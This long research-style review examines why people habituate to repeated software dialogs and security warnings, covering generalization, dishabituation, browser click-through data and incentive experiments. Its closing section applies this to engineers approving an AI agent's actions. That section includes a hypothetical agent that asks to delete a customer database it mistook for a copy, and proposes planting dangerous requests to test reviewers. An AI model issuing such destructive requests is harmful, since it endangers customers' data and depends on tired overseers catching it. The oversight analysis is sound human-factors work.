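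Response time and cursor speed should help, since they don't depend on which button people choose, but their results conflict. Response times fell most for the location request, less for the add-on request and the program file, and not at all for the spreadsheet, which is roughly the order of similarity. Vance and colleagues describe the change for the program file as no different from zero, although its p-value is 0.021. The cursor sped up least for the two similar warnings and most for the program file. If a faster cursor means less attention, as the researchers assume, habituation spread more to the dissimilar warnings. The researchers nevertheless interpret both measures as support for the similarity effect. The cursor results may be reversed because people already moved quickly over the location request when it came first, so they had less room to speed up.

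Answers to a survey after the task mostly support similarity as the explanation. Among people who saw their warning late, those with the add-on request were about 16 times as likely to say they hadn't noticed it as those with either dissimilar warning. No such difference appeared among people who saw their warning first. However, people tended to miss the add-on request more often than the location request (p = 0.064), even though the location request looked even more like the score box.

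### What the duck can rule out

The duck was a control for fatigue. It served the same purpose as the second stimulus that still makes a habituated cat turn its head. If people had merely been tired or bored by the fifteenth picture, they should have dismissed the duck faster too. They took about as long to dismiss it after 15 pictures as after one, and their cursors moved no faster.

The duck result makes fatigue an unlikely explanation for the one-second drop in response time for the location request. It is less useful for the smaller changes because the duck estimate is imprecise. Its 95 percent confidence interval extends to a speedup of about 0.6 seconds, which could account for the whole change for the program file.

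The duck test also can't rule out every kind of learning. Vance and colleagues suggest that by the fifteenth picture, people may have learned where to click or become more absorbed in the task. They had also visited 14 apparently risky websites without coming to harm, which is a reason to be less careful on the next one. And because the score box offered only "continue", participants had practiced clicking through a dialog of that shape. A strange picture of a duck might interrupt any of these habits.

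A better control group would sort 15 pictures without any score boxes and then see the warning. Amer and Maris had such a group, and it responded almost perfectly, but their habituated students had learned a specific wrong answer. Each experiment has a weakness that the other avoids, but it is hard to explain both results without some spread from one dialog to the next.

The notifications in the 2019 experiment also came unusually fast. Participants saw 14 in a few minutes, about half the number an Android user receives in a day. At a slower pace, habituation might spread less to rare warnings, or the spread might last longer.

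### A different look or a different action

In December 2025, Vance and colleagues published a second paper called *The Fog of Warnings*, in *MIS Quarterly*, with two field experiments and one in a brain scanner. They again found that habituation to notifications spreads to security warnings. They also found that designers can reduce the spread by making warnings look different from notifications or require a different action. The field experiments make it less likely that the effect came from a hurried online task.

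The researchers argue that because habituation spreads unconsciously, people may disregard a warning even if they can consciously tell it apart from a notification. The concern ratings from 2019 fit this view. If it is right, teaching people to recognize real warnings will do little to stop them from disregarding one that has the same frame as everyday notifications, since they may act before they apply what they know.

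*Using fMRI to Measure Stimulus Generalization of Software Notification to Security Warnings*, an earlier proposal by Kirwan, Anderson and colleagues, uses schemas to explain why requiring a different action might help. Schemas are mental scripts for a familiar sequence of actions. People who dismiss many notifications learn a script of moving the cursor to the button and clicking. They can still follow it when a warning has a new color, but a slider makes them work out what to do. The students who pressed "No" to the data-loss message may have been following such a script.

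A slider also takes more effort than a click, and effort can discourage people without making them attentive. The proposal's own example is Chrome, whose certificate warnings hide the option to proceed behind an "Advanced" button. Giving routine notifications a slider too could show whether the slider works by interrupting the habit of clicking or by adding effort. If it works by interrupting the habit, it should lose its advantage once people slide away notifications all day, whereas an advantage that comes from effort should mostly remain.

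Habituation might also generalize across devices or sources. The research project's description on CPS-VO, an online hub for researchers who study computer-controlled physical systems, lists a plan to test whether frequent phone notifications weaken responses to rare warnings on a desktop computer. Habituation may also generalize across AI agents that write code. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found that the same reviewers' approval rates rose by similar amounts for three different agents, though it describes this comparison as underpowered.

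A distinct design reserved for rare warnings only has to differ from the dialogs around it, so it avoids the problem of keeping a changing warning new to someone who sees it every day. It can also look the same each time, which lets users learn to recognize it. The design works only while it stays rare. If every team in a company uses the special frame and slider for its own messages, users will see them daily, and habituation to the minor messages will spread to the serious ones.

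## Whether an alarming event restores attention to the old dialog

A rare warning with its own design might also restore attention to the ordinary dialogs around it. Someone who has just dealt with a full-screen malware alert may read the next routine dialog properly, even if they have dismissed it many times before. This would be dishabituation, the eighth property of habituation, in which the response to the *original* stimulus returns after a different stimulus.

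### The three-step test

To show dishabituation, an experimenter repeats a stimulus until the response falls, presents a different stimulus, and then presents the original one again. *Pheromones modulate reward responsiveness and non-associative learning in honey bees* reports a clear example. Bees extend their tongues when they taste sugar water, but they do so less often when a weak solution is offered repeatedly. They responded more when a 50 percent solution replaced the usual 10 percent one, and when the 10 percent solution returned, they still responded more than before the switch. This held in all four groups of 78 to 123 bees.

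Only the bees' response to the 10 percent solution when it was presented again demonstrates dishabituation. Their response to the 50 percent solution shows that they weren't too tired to extend their tongues, but they could have responded to it while still fully habituated to the weaker one.

The same reasoning applies to dialogs. Suppose a user reads a gray dialog for ten seconds the first time and for one second the fiftieth time, then spends eight seconds on a red warning. If the user reads the next gray dialog for four seconds, attention to it has partly returned. If the user reads it for one second again, the user is as habituated to it as before. Sharpless's sleeping cat showed this second pattern when it woke to new tones but slept through the old one in between.

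The 2009 revision of the ten properties, as Uribe-Bahamonde and colleagues quote it, defines dishabituation by the response to the original stimulus. But Smith, Shionoya and colleagues (2009) point out in *Auditory Stimulation Dishabituates Olfactory Responses via Noradrenergic Cortical Modulation* that researchers often use the word for a response to a new stimulus. *Do sheep (Ovis aries) discriminate human emotional odors?* uses it in this looser sense for a "dishabituation phase", in which lambs that had smelled one odor four times were given a different one. More interest in the second odor would show that lambs can tell the two apart, but not that their interest in the first had returned.

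A test that presents the original stimulus again still needs a control group, because the response may recover with time alone. Smith and colleagues included one in an experiment on rats, whose hearts slow briefly when they notice an odor. Their heart rates initially dropped by about 20 beats per minute, but after 100 puffs of the same odor the drop was considerably smaller. The researchers then played a 108-decibel siren shortly before each of four further puffs, and the response returned almost to its original size. Rats that received the same puffs without the siren showed no significant recovery. These groups had only four and five rats, but the response also recovered in six other rats that heard the siren after an infusion of artificial brain fluid.

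### Tests with visual warnings

Research on warnings has often blurred the distinction between dishabituation and stimulus specificity. In *Habituation effects in visual warnings*, Thorley, Hellier and Edworthy (2001) predicted that people would comply less with a repeated warning, and that replacing it with an equally intense warning that looked different would "dishabituate" the response. Higher compliance with the replacement would be evidence of stimulus specificity. To test for dishabituation, the researchers would have to show the first warning again after the replacement.

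The experiment by Amer and Maris, in which more students heeded the data-loss message when it looked more alarming, can cause the same confusion. Serge Egelman, a researcher on security warnings, wrote in a summary for a web-standards mailing list that only a more arousing warning could recapture the users' attention. The students gave that attention to the new message. To find out whether they would also give it to the old one, Amer and Maris would have needed to show another ordinary edit request afterwards and measure how long the students read it.

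The most relevant study is Kim and Wogalter (2009), *Habituation, Dishabituation, and Recovery Effects in Visual Warnings*, because participants saw a familiar warning design, then a new one, then the familiar one again. Participants' habituation returned with the familiar design. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues call this a "recovery" of habituation, though spontaneous recovery is the return of the *response*. According to their summary, the new design did not dishabituate people to the old one.

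This is weak evidence against dishabituation in general. The summary contains no figures, and attention to the familiar design could have risen briefly before falling again. A new warning design may also be too mild to cause dishabituation. *Habituation as optimal filtering* notes that intense new stimuli typically produce more dishabituation, though not in every experiment.

There seems to be no direct test of whether an alarming interruption makes people read an old software dialog again, though existing data might allow a limited one. In the five-day scanner experiment by Vance and colleagues, unchanging warnings appeared in random order among others that jiggled, grew or turned red. Some unchanging warnings must therefore have come right after moving ones, and researchers could check whether those received more fixations than usual. But a jiggling picture in a series of 260 is hardly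 alarming, so finding no increase would be weak evidence about the effect of a real emergency.

### Does the interruption remove habituation or add arousal?

In a thesis on rats that shake their heads when air blows into their ears, Leibrecht described the two main interpretations of dishabituation as "removal of habituation versus superimposed sensitization". Wagner's SOP model predicts that habituation is removed, while dual-process theory predicts added arousal that wears off.

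Steiner and Barry (2014), in *The mechanism of dishabituation*, tried to separate these possibilities in people. They measured skin conductance, which rises briefly when something catches a person's attention and changes more slowly with general arousal. Twenty-four students heard ten identical tones 13 to 15 seconds apart, then one of a different pitch, then the original again. Each student heard the sequence once while just listening and once while silently counting the tones.

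The brief response to the original tone was larger after the odd tone than before it, and general arousal had also risen. If added arousal caused the dishabituation, the students whose arousal rose most should have shown the largest increase in response. The correlation between the two increases was only 0.21 when students listened and 0.17 when they counted, and neither was significant. Steiner and Barry conclude that dishabituation disrupts habituation, as Sokolov had proposed. Their earlier experiment, *Exploring the mechanism of dishabituation* (2011), supported the same conclusion for listening. Its results for counting were inconclusive because the tones came too close together for the response to the odd tone to subside.

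The 2014 result is less decisive than this conclusion suggests. With 24 people, the 95 percent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.21 runs from about −0.21 to 0.57, so a fairly strong link remains possible. The odd tone also replaced an ordinary one, so the ordinary tones before and after it were about 28 seconds apart instead of 14. Part of the recovery may therefore have been spontaneous. Across students and trials, however, higher arousal just before a tone did go with a larger response to it.

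A more direct test is to interrupt animals that haven't habituated. *Temporally specific engagement of distinct neuronal circuits regulating olfactory habituation in Drosophila* describes fruit flies that avoided an odor less after four minutes of exposure. A single 45-volt shock restored their avoidance to normal, but it did not change avoidance in flies new to the odor. Three seconds of vigorous shaking produced the same pattern. Added arousal should have affected both groups, unless the new flies were already avoiding the odor as strongly as they could. The results therefore favor removal of habituation over added arousal as the explanation, at least in flies.

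The rat experiments provide some evidence for both interpretations. In a separate measurement, Smith and colleagues found that repeated loud sounds doubled the level of norepinephrine, a chemical messenger involved in alertness, in the part of the cortex that processes smells. A drug that blocked one type of norepinephrine receptor there prevented the siren from restoring the response. Earlier work had found that norepinephrine can counteract the weakening of connections between neurons that underlies habituation to odors, so the researchers think the siren reversed some of that weakening. But norepinephrine can also strengthen other brain areas' responses to smells, so they think sensitization probably contributed too.

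An experiment on dialogs could combine these controls. Participants would answer a plain dialog many times. Half would then hear a siren while the others waited equally long, and everyone would see the same dialog again. If those who heard the siren read it more than those who waited, that would show dishabituation. Another group would hear the siren before seeing the dialog for the first time. If they also read it more closely than newcomers who heard no siren, added arousal would be the simpler explanation for both results.

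### When the alarm itself becomes routine

The ninth property, habituation of dishabituation, is that the interrupting stimulus restores less of the old response each time it recurs. Smith and colleagues mention a possible reason, which is that the brain's locus coeruleus, the source of much of the cortex's norepinephrine, responds most strongly to new stimuli and adapts quickly when they repeat. A company that sounds an alarm every week to keep employees alert would then regain less of their attention each time.

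How quickly this happens is unclear. *Neurophysiological measurements of planarian brain activity* describes recordings from seven flatworm preparations that habituated to a weak vibration in three successive sessions. After each session, a second of harmful ultraviolet light dishabituated them, and their response to the light didn't differ significantly between sessions. This doesn't contradict the ninth property, which concerns how much of the response to the *vibration* returns. Three flashes may also be too few to show a decline, since an intense stimulus should lose its effect slowly. Still, the result suggests that a strong interruption can work more than once.

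No one seems to have measured this decline with dialogs. Researchers would first have to find an interruption that restores attention to an old dialog, then repeat it and see whether it restores less attention each time.

### Incidents, planted tests and losses

Outside the laboratory, alarming events usually carry information. A rat learns nothing about an odor from a siren, but an engineer can learn from a security incident that a familiar dialog sometimes precedes real damage. The engineer may then read the dialog again for good reason. This renewed attention would formally pass the three-step test, but it would result from new learning about risk.

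*Repeated Measures Testing of Driver Collision Warning* (2015) describes a known concern in tests of collision alerts, that a first threat leads drivers to expect another and so biases later results. In its experiment, 32 drivers faced a collision threat in each of two simulated drives, and one group of eight received no alert in either. If that group braked faster in the second drive, the reason could not be renewed attention to an alert.

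The two explanations predict different results in several situations:

| Situation | If the event causes dishabituation | If people learn about risk |
|---|---|---|
| The event is startling but has nothing to do with the dialog | People read the old dialog more closely | Little changes |
| People hear a calm account of an incident | Little changes | People become more careful |
| People have never seen the dialog before | Little changes, unless general arousal is responsible | They start out more careful |
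| A quiet week passes | The effect has probably faded | Much of the effect can remain |

The last row is the least certain. Uribe-Bahamonde and colleagues describe the recovery in dishabituation as transient, but the effect of a lesson can also fade if people forget it or decide after a safe week that it no longer applies.

Suppose an engineer approves a command that wipes a customer database, and the whole team reads the agent's prompts more carefully the next day. Most of this change would probably come from learning, especially if a new colleague who has only heard about the incident is just as careful. A night's rest could also have restored some attention. To find evidence of dishabituation, a researcher would have to observe the engineers within minutes of the incident and check whether they also read unrelated dialogs more closely.

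A planted test item is a dangerous request that someone inserts to see whether reviewers refuse it. Reviewers who notice it learn that dangerous requests occur, and those who are later told it was a test learn that someone is checking. If either group then takes more care, the main reason is probably learning rather than dishabituation. Reviewers who miss the item and never hear about it have seen just another routine dialog, so there is no reason to expect dishabituation in them. If the feedback comes as a startling message, arousal may add to its effect. Researchers could estimate how much by comparing it with an equally startling message about something irrelevant.

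A sudden loss is even harder to interpret because it both upsets people and teaches them something. If the students in Amer and Maris's experiment had seen another edit request after losing their orders, many would probably have read it. In Hall and Rodríguez's theory, a stimulus loses its effect because nothing follows it. On this theory, the students' renewed attention could last, because they had just learned that something can follow. The same ambiguity arises when people heed a dialog after losing money. To isolate the effect of being upset, an experimenter could impose an equal loss unrelated to dialogs, such as a computer crash that no answer could have prevented. If people then read the old dialog more closely for a few minutes, dishabituation would be a reasonable explanation.

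## Other reasons people click through, and how to tell them apart

People can start heeding a dialog again because they have learned something about risk. They can also stop heeding it for reasons unrelated to habituation, and the click looks the same whatever the reason. They may click out of habit or fatigue, trust a program that has never harmed them, or have decided that reading isn't worth the time. They may also miss the dangerous case because it is so rare, or may never have understood the message.

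### What early studies could infer

Seven of the studies that Vance and colleagues reviewed only inferred habituation, and another explanation fits several of them at least as well. In 2011, Sotirakopoulos and colleagues found poor adherence to every browser warning they tested and attributed it to habituation. But Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, point out that more than 40 percent of those participants said the laboratory had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

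Later researchers also cited a 2007 online-banking experiment by Schechter and colleagues as evidence of habituation, because most participants continued past increasingly alarming warnings. At the browser's certificate warning, 53 percent of all 57 participants clicked through, compared with 36 percent of those using their own passwords rather than playing a role. Nothing suggests that the role-players had seen more warnings before the experiment, but they had less to lose.

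Two other studies in the review found that people who recognized a warning were more likely to ignore it. Repetition could explain this, but so could a prior tendency to ignore warnings, since someone who always continues to risky websites will see more warnings and recognize more of them.

### What browser data added

Akhawe and Felt collected their data outside the laboratory, from reports that Chrome and Firefox sent with users' consent. The data covered 25.4 million warnings, mostly from May and June 2013. The table shows how often users clicked through.

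| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate error | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Click-through rates ranged from 7 to 70 percent, so people don't ignore security warnings in general. The malware and phishing warnings were almost always correct, while certificate errors often came from badly configured but harmless websites. A user who weighs the risk would therefore ignore certificate warnings more often, but so would a user who has habituated to them through frequent exposure.

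Some users were clearly still reading. In Firefox's dialog for adding an exception, users unticked the preselected box for remembering the exception 21 percent of the time. Chrome users clicked through 82 percent of warnings about an untrusted issuer but only 57 percent of those about an expired certificate. Akhawe and Felt suggest that an expired certificate surprises people because the website used to work, whereas a website whose certificate has an untrusted issuer produces the same warning on every visit.

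The gap between the browsers' click-through rates arose partly because Firefox remembered exceptions permanently by default, while Chrome showed the warning again. If someone turned back at the warning for one faulty website and clicked through to another nine times, Chrome would record nine click-throughs in ten warnings (90 percent), while Firefox would record one in two (50 percent).

In *A Week to Remember* (2016), Weinberger and Felt randomly assigned Chrome users to six policies for how long the browser remembered an exception, and analyzed 1.6 million warnings. Adherence was 56 percent when Chrome forgot exceptions at each restart, 70 percent when it remembered them for a week and 75 percent when it remembered them for three months. Remembering exceptions for longer would have raised adherence even if nobody's attention had changed, because it removed repeat click-throughs from the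 count. Seeing fewer repeated warnings may also have made people more attentive.

The other measure is more informative about habituation. Of the people who saw a warning they had overridden before, 16 percent heeded it under the restart policy, 21 percent after a week and 26 percent after three months. This looks like spontaneous recovery over much longer breaks than the laboratory studies covered. But someone who returns to a website after three months may need it less, or may have forgotten why they trusted it.

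### Messages that people misunderstand

Adherence to Chrome's certificate warning also rose, from 37 to 62 percent, after a redesign described in *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015). The new version used simpler words and a bright blue button for leaving, and it hid the gray link for continuing behind "Advanced". But in surveys with 7,537 responses, people understood the new text little better than the old.

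People can seriously misunderstand these warnings. The warnings are about someone intercepting the connection, but people in earlier studies thought they were about viruses, and one felt safe because they owned a Mac. In another study, six inexperienced users said they could ignore the warning on a bank's website because banks have good security. But an error there is more suspicious, since a bank is unlikely to misconfigure its website. Someone who trusts the bank's security in this way could read the whole warning and still make the wrong choice.

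Malkin and Egelman (2018), in *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings*, surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users about real warnings as they encountered them. Users gave many reasons for heeding or ignoring a warning, and these varied with context. No single failure, such as habituation, dominated. The survey is good evidence that other reasons are common, but weaker evidence against habituation, because people may not notice it in themselves.

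### Habit

A habit forms when a person repeatedly does something after the same cue and gets what they want. Clicking "OK" fits this pattern well because it makes the dialog go away. Habituation, by contrast, doesn't require any action. People shown warnings in a brain scanner habituate to them even though they can't dismiss them.

Vance and colleagues call habit associative learning and habituation nonassociative learning. The distinction is less clear in Wagner's theory, where long-term habituation depends on an association between the stimulus and its surroundings. For dialogs, a practical test is more useful than the classification. If a researcher swaps the two buttons and leaves everything else unchanged, a person acting from habit will tend to click where their usual button was. A person who merely skims the text still has to find the right button.

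### Fatigue and overload

General tiredness should weaken responses to every dialog, including new ones. The 2019 generalization experiment included a picture of a duck to check for this. In hospitals, "alert fatigue" can mean several things. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes overload, where clinicians receive more information than they can sort through, from desensitization, where they respond less to the same alert over time.

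They tested both on the records of 112 primary care clinicians, which included almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care and 326,000 drug alerts. The number of patients or visits per year made no difference. But clinicians were 30 percent less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10 percent less likely for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time.

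The last result may not contradict habituation, because the new reminders arrived in a system where clinicians typically received more than 4,000 a year, and habituation to the old ones could have spread to the new ones from the start. The effect of repeats is also ambiguous, because a doctor who had a good reason to decline a reminder last month usually still has it. The study also compared clinicians with one another, so those who received more repeats may have differed in other ways. In an earlier study that Ancker and colleagues cite, the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial did fall, from about 50 to 35 percent over 36 weeks.

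People may also dismiss a prompt because of when it appears. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for something else. A rested doctor seeing such an alert for the first time might do the same.

### Justified trust

Someone who has answered many prompts without harm has evidence that the next one is probably harmless. If 3 percent of prompts caused visible harm, the chance of seeing 100 harmless ones in a row would be 0.97^100, or about 5 percent, so after 100 uneventful prompts a user can be fairly confident that the rate is below 3 percent. Trust calibration is the research term for matching one's trust in a system to its actual reliability.

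The calculation is reliable only if past harm would have been noticeable and future prompts will resemble past ones. Neither is certain in security, where a stolen password may cause no visible trouble for months and an attacker may wait until the user feels safe.

False alarms also reduce trust in the warning. Weinberger and Felt quote the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz, who argued in 1984 that each false alarm makes a warning system less credible. This loss of trust is easy to confuse with habituation because false alarms are usually frequent. True alarms shouldn't reduce trust, however many there are, but people can habituate to both true and false alarms.

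### A reasoned refusal to read

People may know that a warning is occasionally right and still decide that reading it isn't worth the effort. Herley (2009) made this argument in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*. He estimated that phishing cost American internet users $60 million a year, or 33 cents each. That was less than three minutes' pay at the minimum wage, so any phishing advice that required more time than that each year used up time worth more than the losses it could prevent. Banks also absorbed most of the losses, which gave users even less reason to make the effort.

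Economists call it rational inattention when people withhold attention that costs more than it brings in. For a single dialog, reading pays if

p × h × L > c

where p is the chance that the dialog is dangerous, h the chance that reading it prevents the harm, L the loss and c the cost of the time. Ten seconds of work at $36 an hour cost 10 cents. If one dialog in 10,000 is dangerous and reading always prevents the harm, reading every dialog pays only if the loss exceeds $1,000.

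Herley considered practically all certificate errors false alarms and knew of no case in which a certificate warning had saved a user from harm. That claim is harder to defend now, because Felt and colleagues list attacks on Syrian users of Facebook and Chinese users of Google and GitHub in which browsers did show warnings. The argument also uses average losses, and a dissident whose messages are intercepted can lose far more than 33 cents. But Herley is still right that people who skip a warning aren't necessarily inattentive, and that making the warning more noticeable won't change a decision they have good reasons for.

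### Dangers that are rare

People searching for something rare often miss it. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which the miss rate rose from 7 to 30 percent when the share of pictures with a target fell from 50 to 1 percent. Radiologists and airport baggage screeners show this low-prevalence effect too.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, explain that the main cause is a change in how much evidence people require before they report a target. Their ability to tell targets from other items changes little. Signal detection theory shows how this can happen. Suppose each item gives an impression of danger that varies around an average, and the averages for harmless and dangerous items are d′ = 3 standard deviations apart. A reviewer refuses every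 item above some cutoff. If a share p of the items is dangerous, the cutoff with the fewest total errors, measured from the harmless average, is

cutoff = d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p)/d′

| Share that is dangerous | Best cutoff | Dangerous items missed | Harmless items refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.50 | 7% | 7% |
| 1% | 3.03 | 51% | 0.1% |

The reviewer in the second row can tell dangerous items from safe ones as well as the reviewer in the first row and makes fewer errors overall, but misses half of the dangerous items. The second reviewer's cutoff treats a miss and a needless refusal as equally bad. If a miss does far more harm, a lower cutoff is better.

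People also give up searching sooner when targets are rare. With a dialog, this could look exactly like habituation, because the person reads less and answers faster. But rarity can't explain all the evidence. In the five-day scanner experiment, participants had no rare target to find, yet their fixations fell. In the app-store experiment, 37 percent of the warnings listed a forbidden permission, so forbidden permissions were not rare.

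Whether the effect appears may depend on feedback. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on road hazards and blood cells in which people were more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, but only if they learned after each answer whether they were right. Dialogs seldom provide this feedback, so the effect might be weaker there. But users may take the absence of visible harm as confirmation that they answered correctly.

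The low-prevalence effect is hard to remove. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more of the rare ones. False alarms also rose, as one would expect if people had lowered their cutoff for reporting a target. Habit can also contribute. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that searchers sometimes get so used to answering "absent" that they do it too soon.

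### When a wrong click costs money

In most experiments on warnings, participants lose nothing by ignoring one, so inattention and indifference look alike. Busse and colleagues addressed this in two steps. They first used the original software to replicate the 2014 experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues with a plain dialog and the swipe. These are the shares of people who pressed "no" the first time the new message told them to, calculated from the published counts.

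| Showings before the new message | Plain, 2014 | Plain, replication | Swipe, 2014 | Swipe, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 28% | 58% | 55% |
| 3 | 40% | 22% | 58% | 44% |
| 20 | 21% | 15% | 55% | 37% |

The replication found the same decline for the plain dialog, and the swipe again did better. But repetition had not seemed to affect the swipe in 2014, whereas in the replication its success fell by 18 percentage points, more than chance would easily explain (p ≈ 0.015). The case that swiping works by forcing people to read is therefore weaker than the original result suggested.

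The extension had 1,236 participants. Each dialog stated who had signed a message and asked whether to show it. The messages turned out to be inspirational quotes. Participants were told to accept messages signed by the University of Bonn and refuse those signed by "Unknown". Both buttons always worked. Participants saw 1, 3 or 20 harmless dialogs, then a test phase of 41 dialogs, the first of which was always from "Unknown".

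Some participants earned 2.5 or 10 cents for each correct acceptance, up to 50 cents. If they accepted a message from "Unknown", they lost everything they had earned so far, while refusing a message cost them nothing. These incentives imitate a real warning, where clicking through usually gets people what they want but occasionally does serious damage. A third group had no bonus. The researchers later offered everyone the full 50 cents regardless of performance.

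The effects on the share of wrong choices, in percentage points, were as follows.

| Condition | Change in wrong choices | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 harmless dialogs first, instead of 1 | +3 | −4 to +10 |
| 20 harmless dialogs first, instead of 1 | +16 | +9 to +23 |
| Bonus of 2.5 cents, instead of none | −12 | −18 to −7 |
| Bonus of 10 cents, instead of none | −14 | −20 to −9 |

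The first two rows are for the plain dialog. Swiping made little difference after 1 or 3 harmless dialogs but removed most of the increase in errors seen after 20. Either bonus prevented nearly as many errors as the 20 dialogs added. The two bonuses differed by only two points, which is well within the margin of error, although Busse and colleagues say the larger one worked better. Their data on when people first lost money are also less consistent, because after only 1 or 3 harmless dialogs, participants with the small bonus tended to make their first mistake sooner than those with none.

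Busse and colleagues also asked whether a first loss made people more careful. Those who had more money when they first lost it avoided further losses slightly more often (Kendall's τ = 0.13, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The size of the first loss had no significant relationship with the final payout (τ = 0.05). The researchers conclude that a bad experience sharpens attention, at least for a short time. But this analysis only compares large losses with small ones and has no comparison with people who lost nothing. Participants with more to lose may also have been more careful from the start, and the published figures don't show how quickly any effect faded.

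The task was unusual because answering dialogs was the participants' only job. The loss was also immediate and obvious, unlike a malware infection discovered weeks later. Dangerous dialogs were also rarer for participants who began with a longer series of harmless ones. Participants who began with one harmless dialog saw an "Unknown" message about half the time after that, compared with about a quarter of the time for those who began with three and about 7% of the time for those who began with 20. The 16-point increase could therefore come from repetition, rarity or both.

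### What consequences mean for the theory

In the strict sense, habituation depends on repetition and shouldn't depend on what a response is worth. The effect of the 50-cent bonus shows that, after repetition, participants could still read the dialog and notice who signed the message when they had a reason to.

This is consistent with habituation, because reading involves both involuntary and deliberate attention. A familiar dialog may no longer draw the eye, but a person with money at stake can still choose to look at it. On this view, the bonus compensates for habituation without removing it, so errors should return soon after the bonus ends. Dual-process theory allows another explanation, in which the risk of losing money raises arousal, which strengthens the response.

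Hall and Rodríguez's theory gives consequences a larger role. If they are right, a dialog that sometimes costs 50 cents should lose less of its effect with repetition, and the bonus should help most after 20 harmless dialogs. Busse and colleagues considered models with this pattern, but in the best-fitting model the bonus helped equally at every level of repetition. This is some evidence against the prediction, though the study could have missed a modest interaction.

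Repetition may explain why a dialog stops attracting attention, but it can't fully explain what people click, because whether they make the effort to read the dialog also depends on what they expect to gain or lose.

### Tests that separate the explanations

The table shows what each explanation predicts if it alone applies. Most of these predictions follow from the explanation's mechanism and still need testing on dialogs.

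| Explanation | A rest | A new look | An unrelated interruption | Higher stakes | More dialogs are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Attention partly returns | Attention returns if the look is different enough | Attention may return briefly | Little change in the strict theory | No change if the number of showings is the same |
| Habit | Little change | Little change unless the required action differs | Little change | Slips continue | Slow change, as people learn a new response |
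| Fatigue | Responses to all dialogs recover | Little change | A brief lift | A temporary improvement | No change |
| Justified trust | No change | Little change | No change | More care | More care once people notice harm |
| Reasoned refusal | No change | No change | No change | More care | More care once people know the rate |
| Rare targets | No change | No change unless danger is easier to see | No change | Fewer misses, more needless refusals | Fewer misses, more needless refusals |
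| Misunderstanding | No change | No change unless the wording is clearer | No change | More refusals, but no better judgment | No change without an explanation |

Raising the stakes is a poor test on its own, because several explanations predict that people would then do better. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that reward also reduces the low-prevalence effect. Trust and reasoned refusal differ only slightly in the table, but making the text much shorter could help tell them apart. People who skip a dialog because it takes too long would start reading it, while people who skip it because they consider it safe would have no new reason to read it.

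The overnight recovery in the eye-tracking data fits habituation or fatigue better than the other explanations. The strong response to one-off pictures in the earlier scanner experiment counts against fatigue, and the slower decline when warnings changed also favors habituation. But these results concern attention, and the user's choice after seeing a warning can have other causes.

Rarity and repetition are harder to separate, because a long run of harmless dialogs involves both. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that people miss fewer rare targets when probe trials are added, but such a result can't show whether rarity or repetition caused the misses on a dialog. An experiment would have to vary the two independently. For instance, some people could see 20 dialogs and others 200, with one in two dangerous for half of each group and one in 20 for the rest. If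 people miss more late in the long series while the share of dangerous dialogs stays the same, the cause is repetition or fatigue, and a few unfamiliar dialogs at the end could distinguish those. If they miss more when danger is rare, in series of equal length, the cause is rarity.

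## What the properties predict for engineers approving agent actions

For example, an engineer might be on call for a company's servers from Monday to Friday, with an operations agent that investigates alerts and asks for her approval about twelve times a shift. Most requests are to read logs, some to restart a service, and a few to change a configuration setting. They all appear in the same frame with the same two buttons. Late on Friday, after 60 of these prompts, the agent asks to delete the disk that holds a customer database, which it has mistaken for an old copy. The agent normally restarts a service by deleting the running copy, which the system then replaces, so the routine command and the destructive one begin with the same words.

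Twelve prompts a shift is a slow pace, since a single coding task can trigger dozens (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*). But it keeps the example close to the app-store experiment, which provides the only published model of how warnings lose their effect over weeks.

Researchers could track the engineer's attention through her response times in the agent's logs, and plant dangerous-looking requests to measure how often she catches them. Approving a planted request doesn't have to run anything dangerous. In a study described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), paid testers saw the text of a dangerous command, but approving it had no dangerous effect.

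### A prediction from each property

Response decrement predicts that the engineer will spend less time on each log request as Monday's shift goes on, until the time levels off. Ending the shift with a prompt in an unfamiliar design would test whether tiredness explains the decline. The fifth property predicts that her attention to a large red frame will fade more slowly than her attention to a small gray one.

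Because of spontaneous recovery, Tuesday's first request should hold the engineer's attention longer than Monday's last, but not as long as Monday's first. Potentiation predicts that by Thursday she will return to the previous evening's hurried pace after fewer prompts than on Tuesday. This prediction is among the less secure because the evidence for potentiation in dialogs is mixed.

Suppose an outage on Wednesday causes all twelve of an engineer's prompts for the day to arrive within twenty minutes. The fourth property predicts that her attention will fall further by the twelfth prompt than it did on a quiet day, then recover sooner. Time pressure during the outage could also affect her attention, so a fair test would compare equally urgent drills with different gaps between prompts.

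The sixth property predicts that even prompts nobody reads do harm, because they delay the return of attention to later ones. Suppose that by noon on Thursday, two equally inattentive engineers are approving log requests without reading them. The agent sends one of them another 30 that afternoon, while the other gets no more prompts that day. On Friday morning, the second engineer should start reading again sooner.

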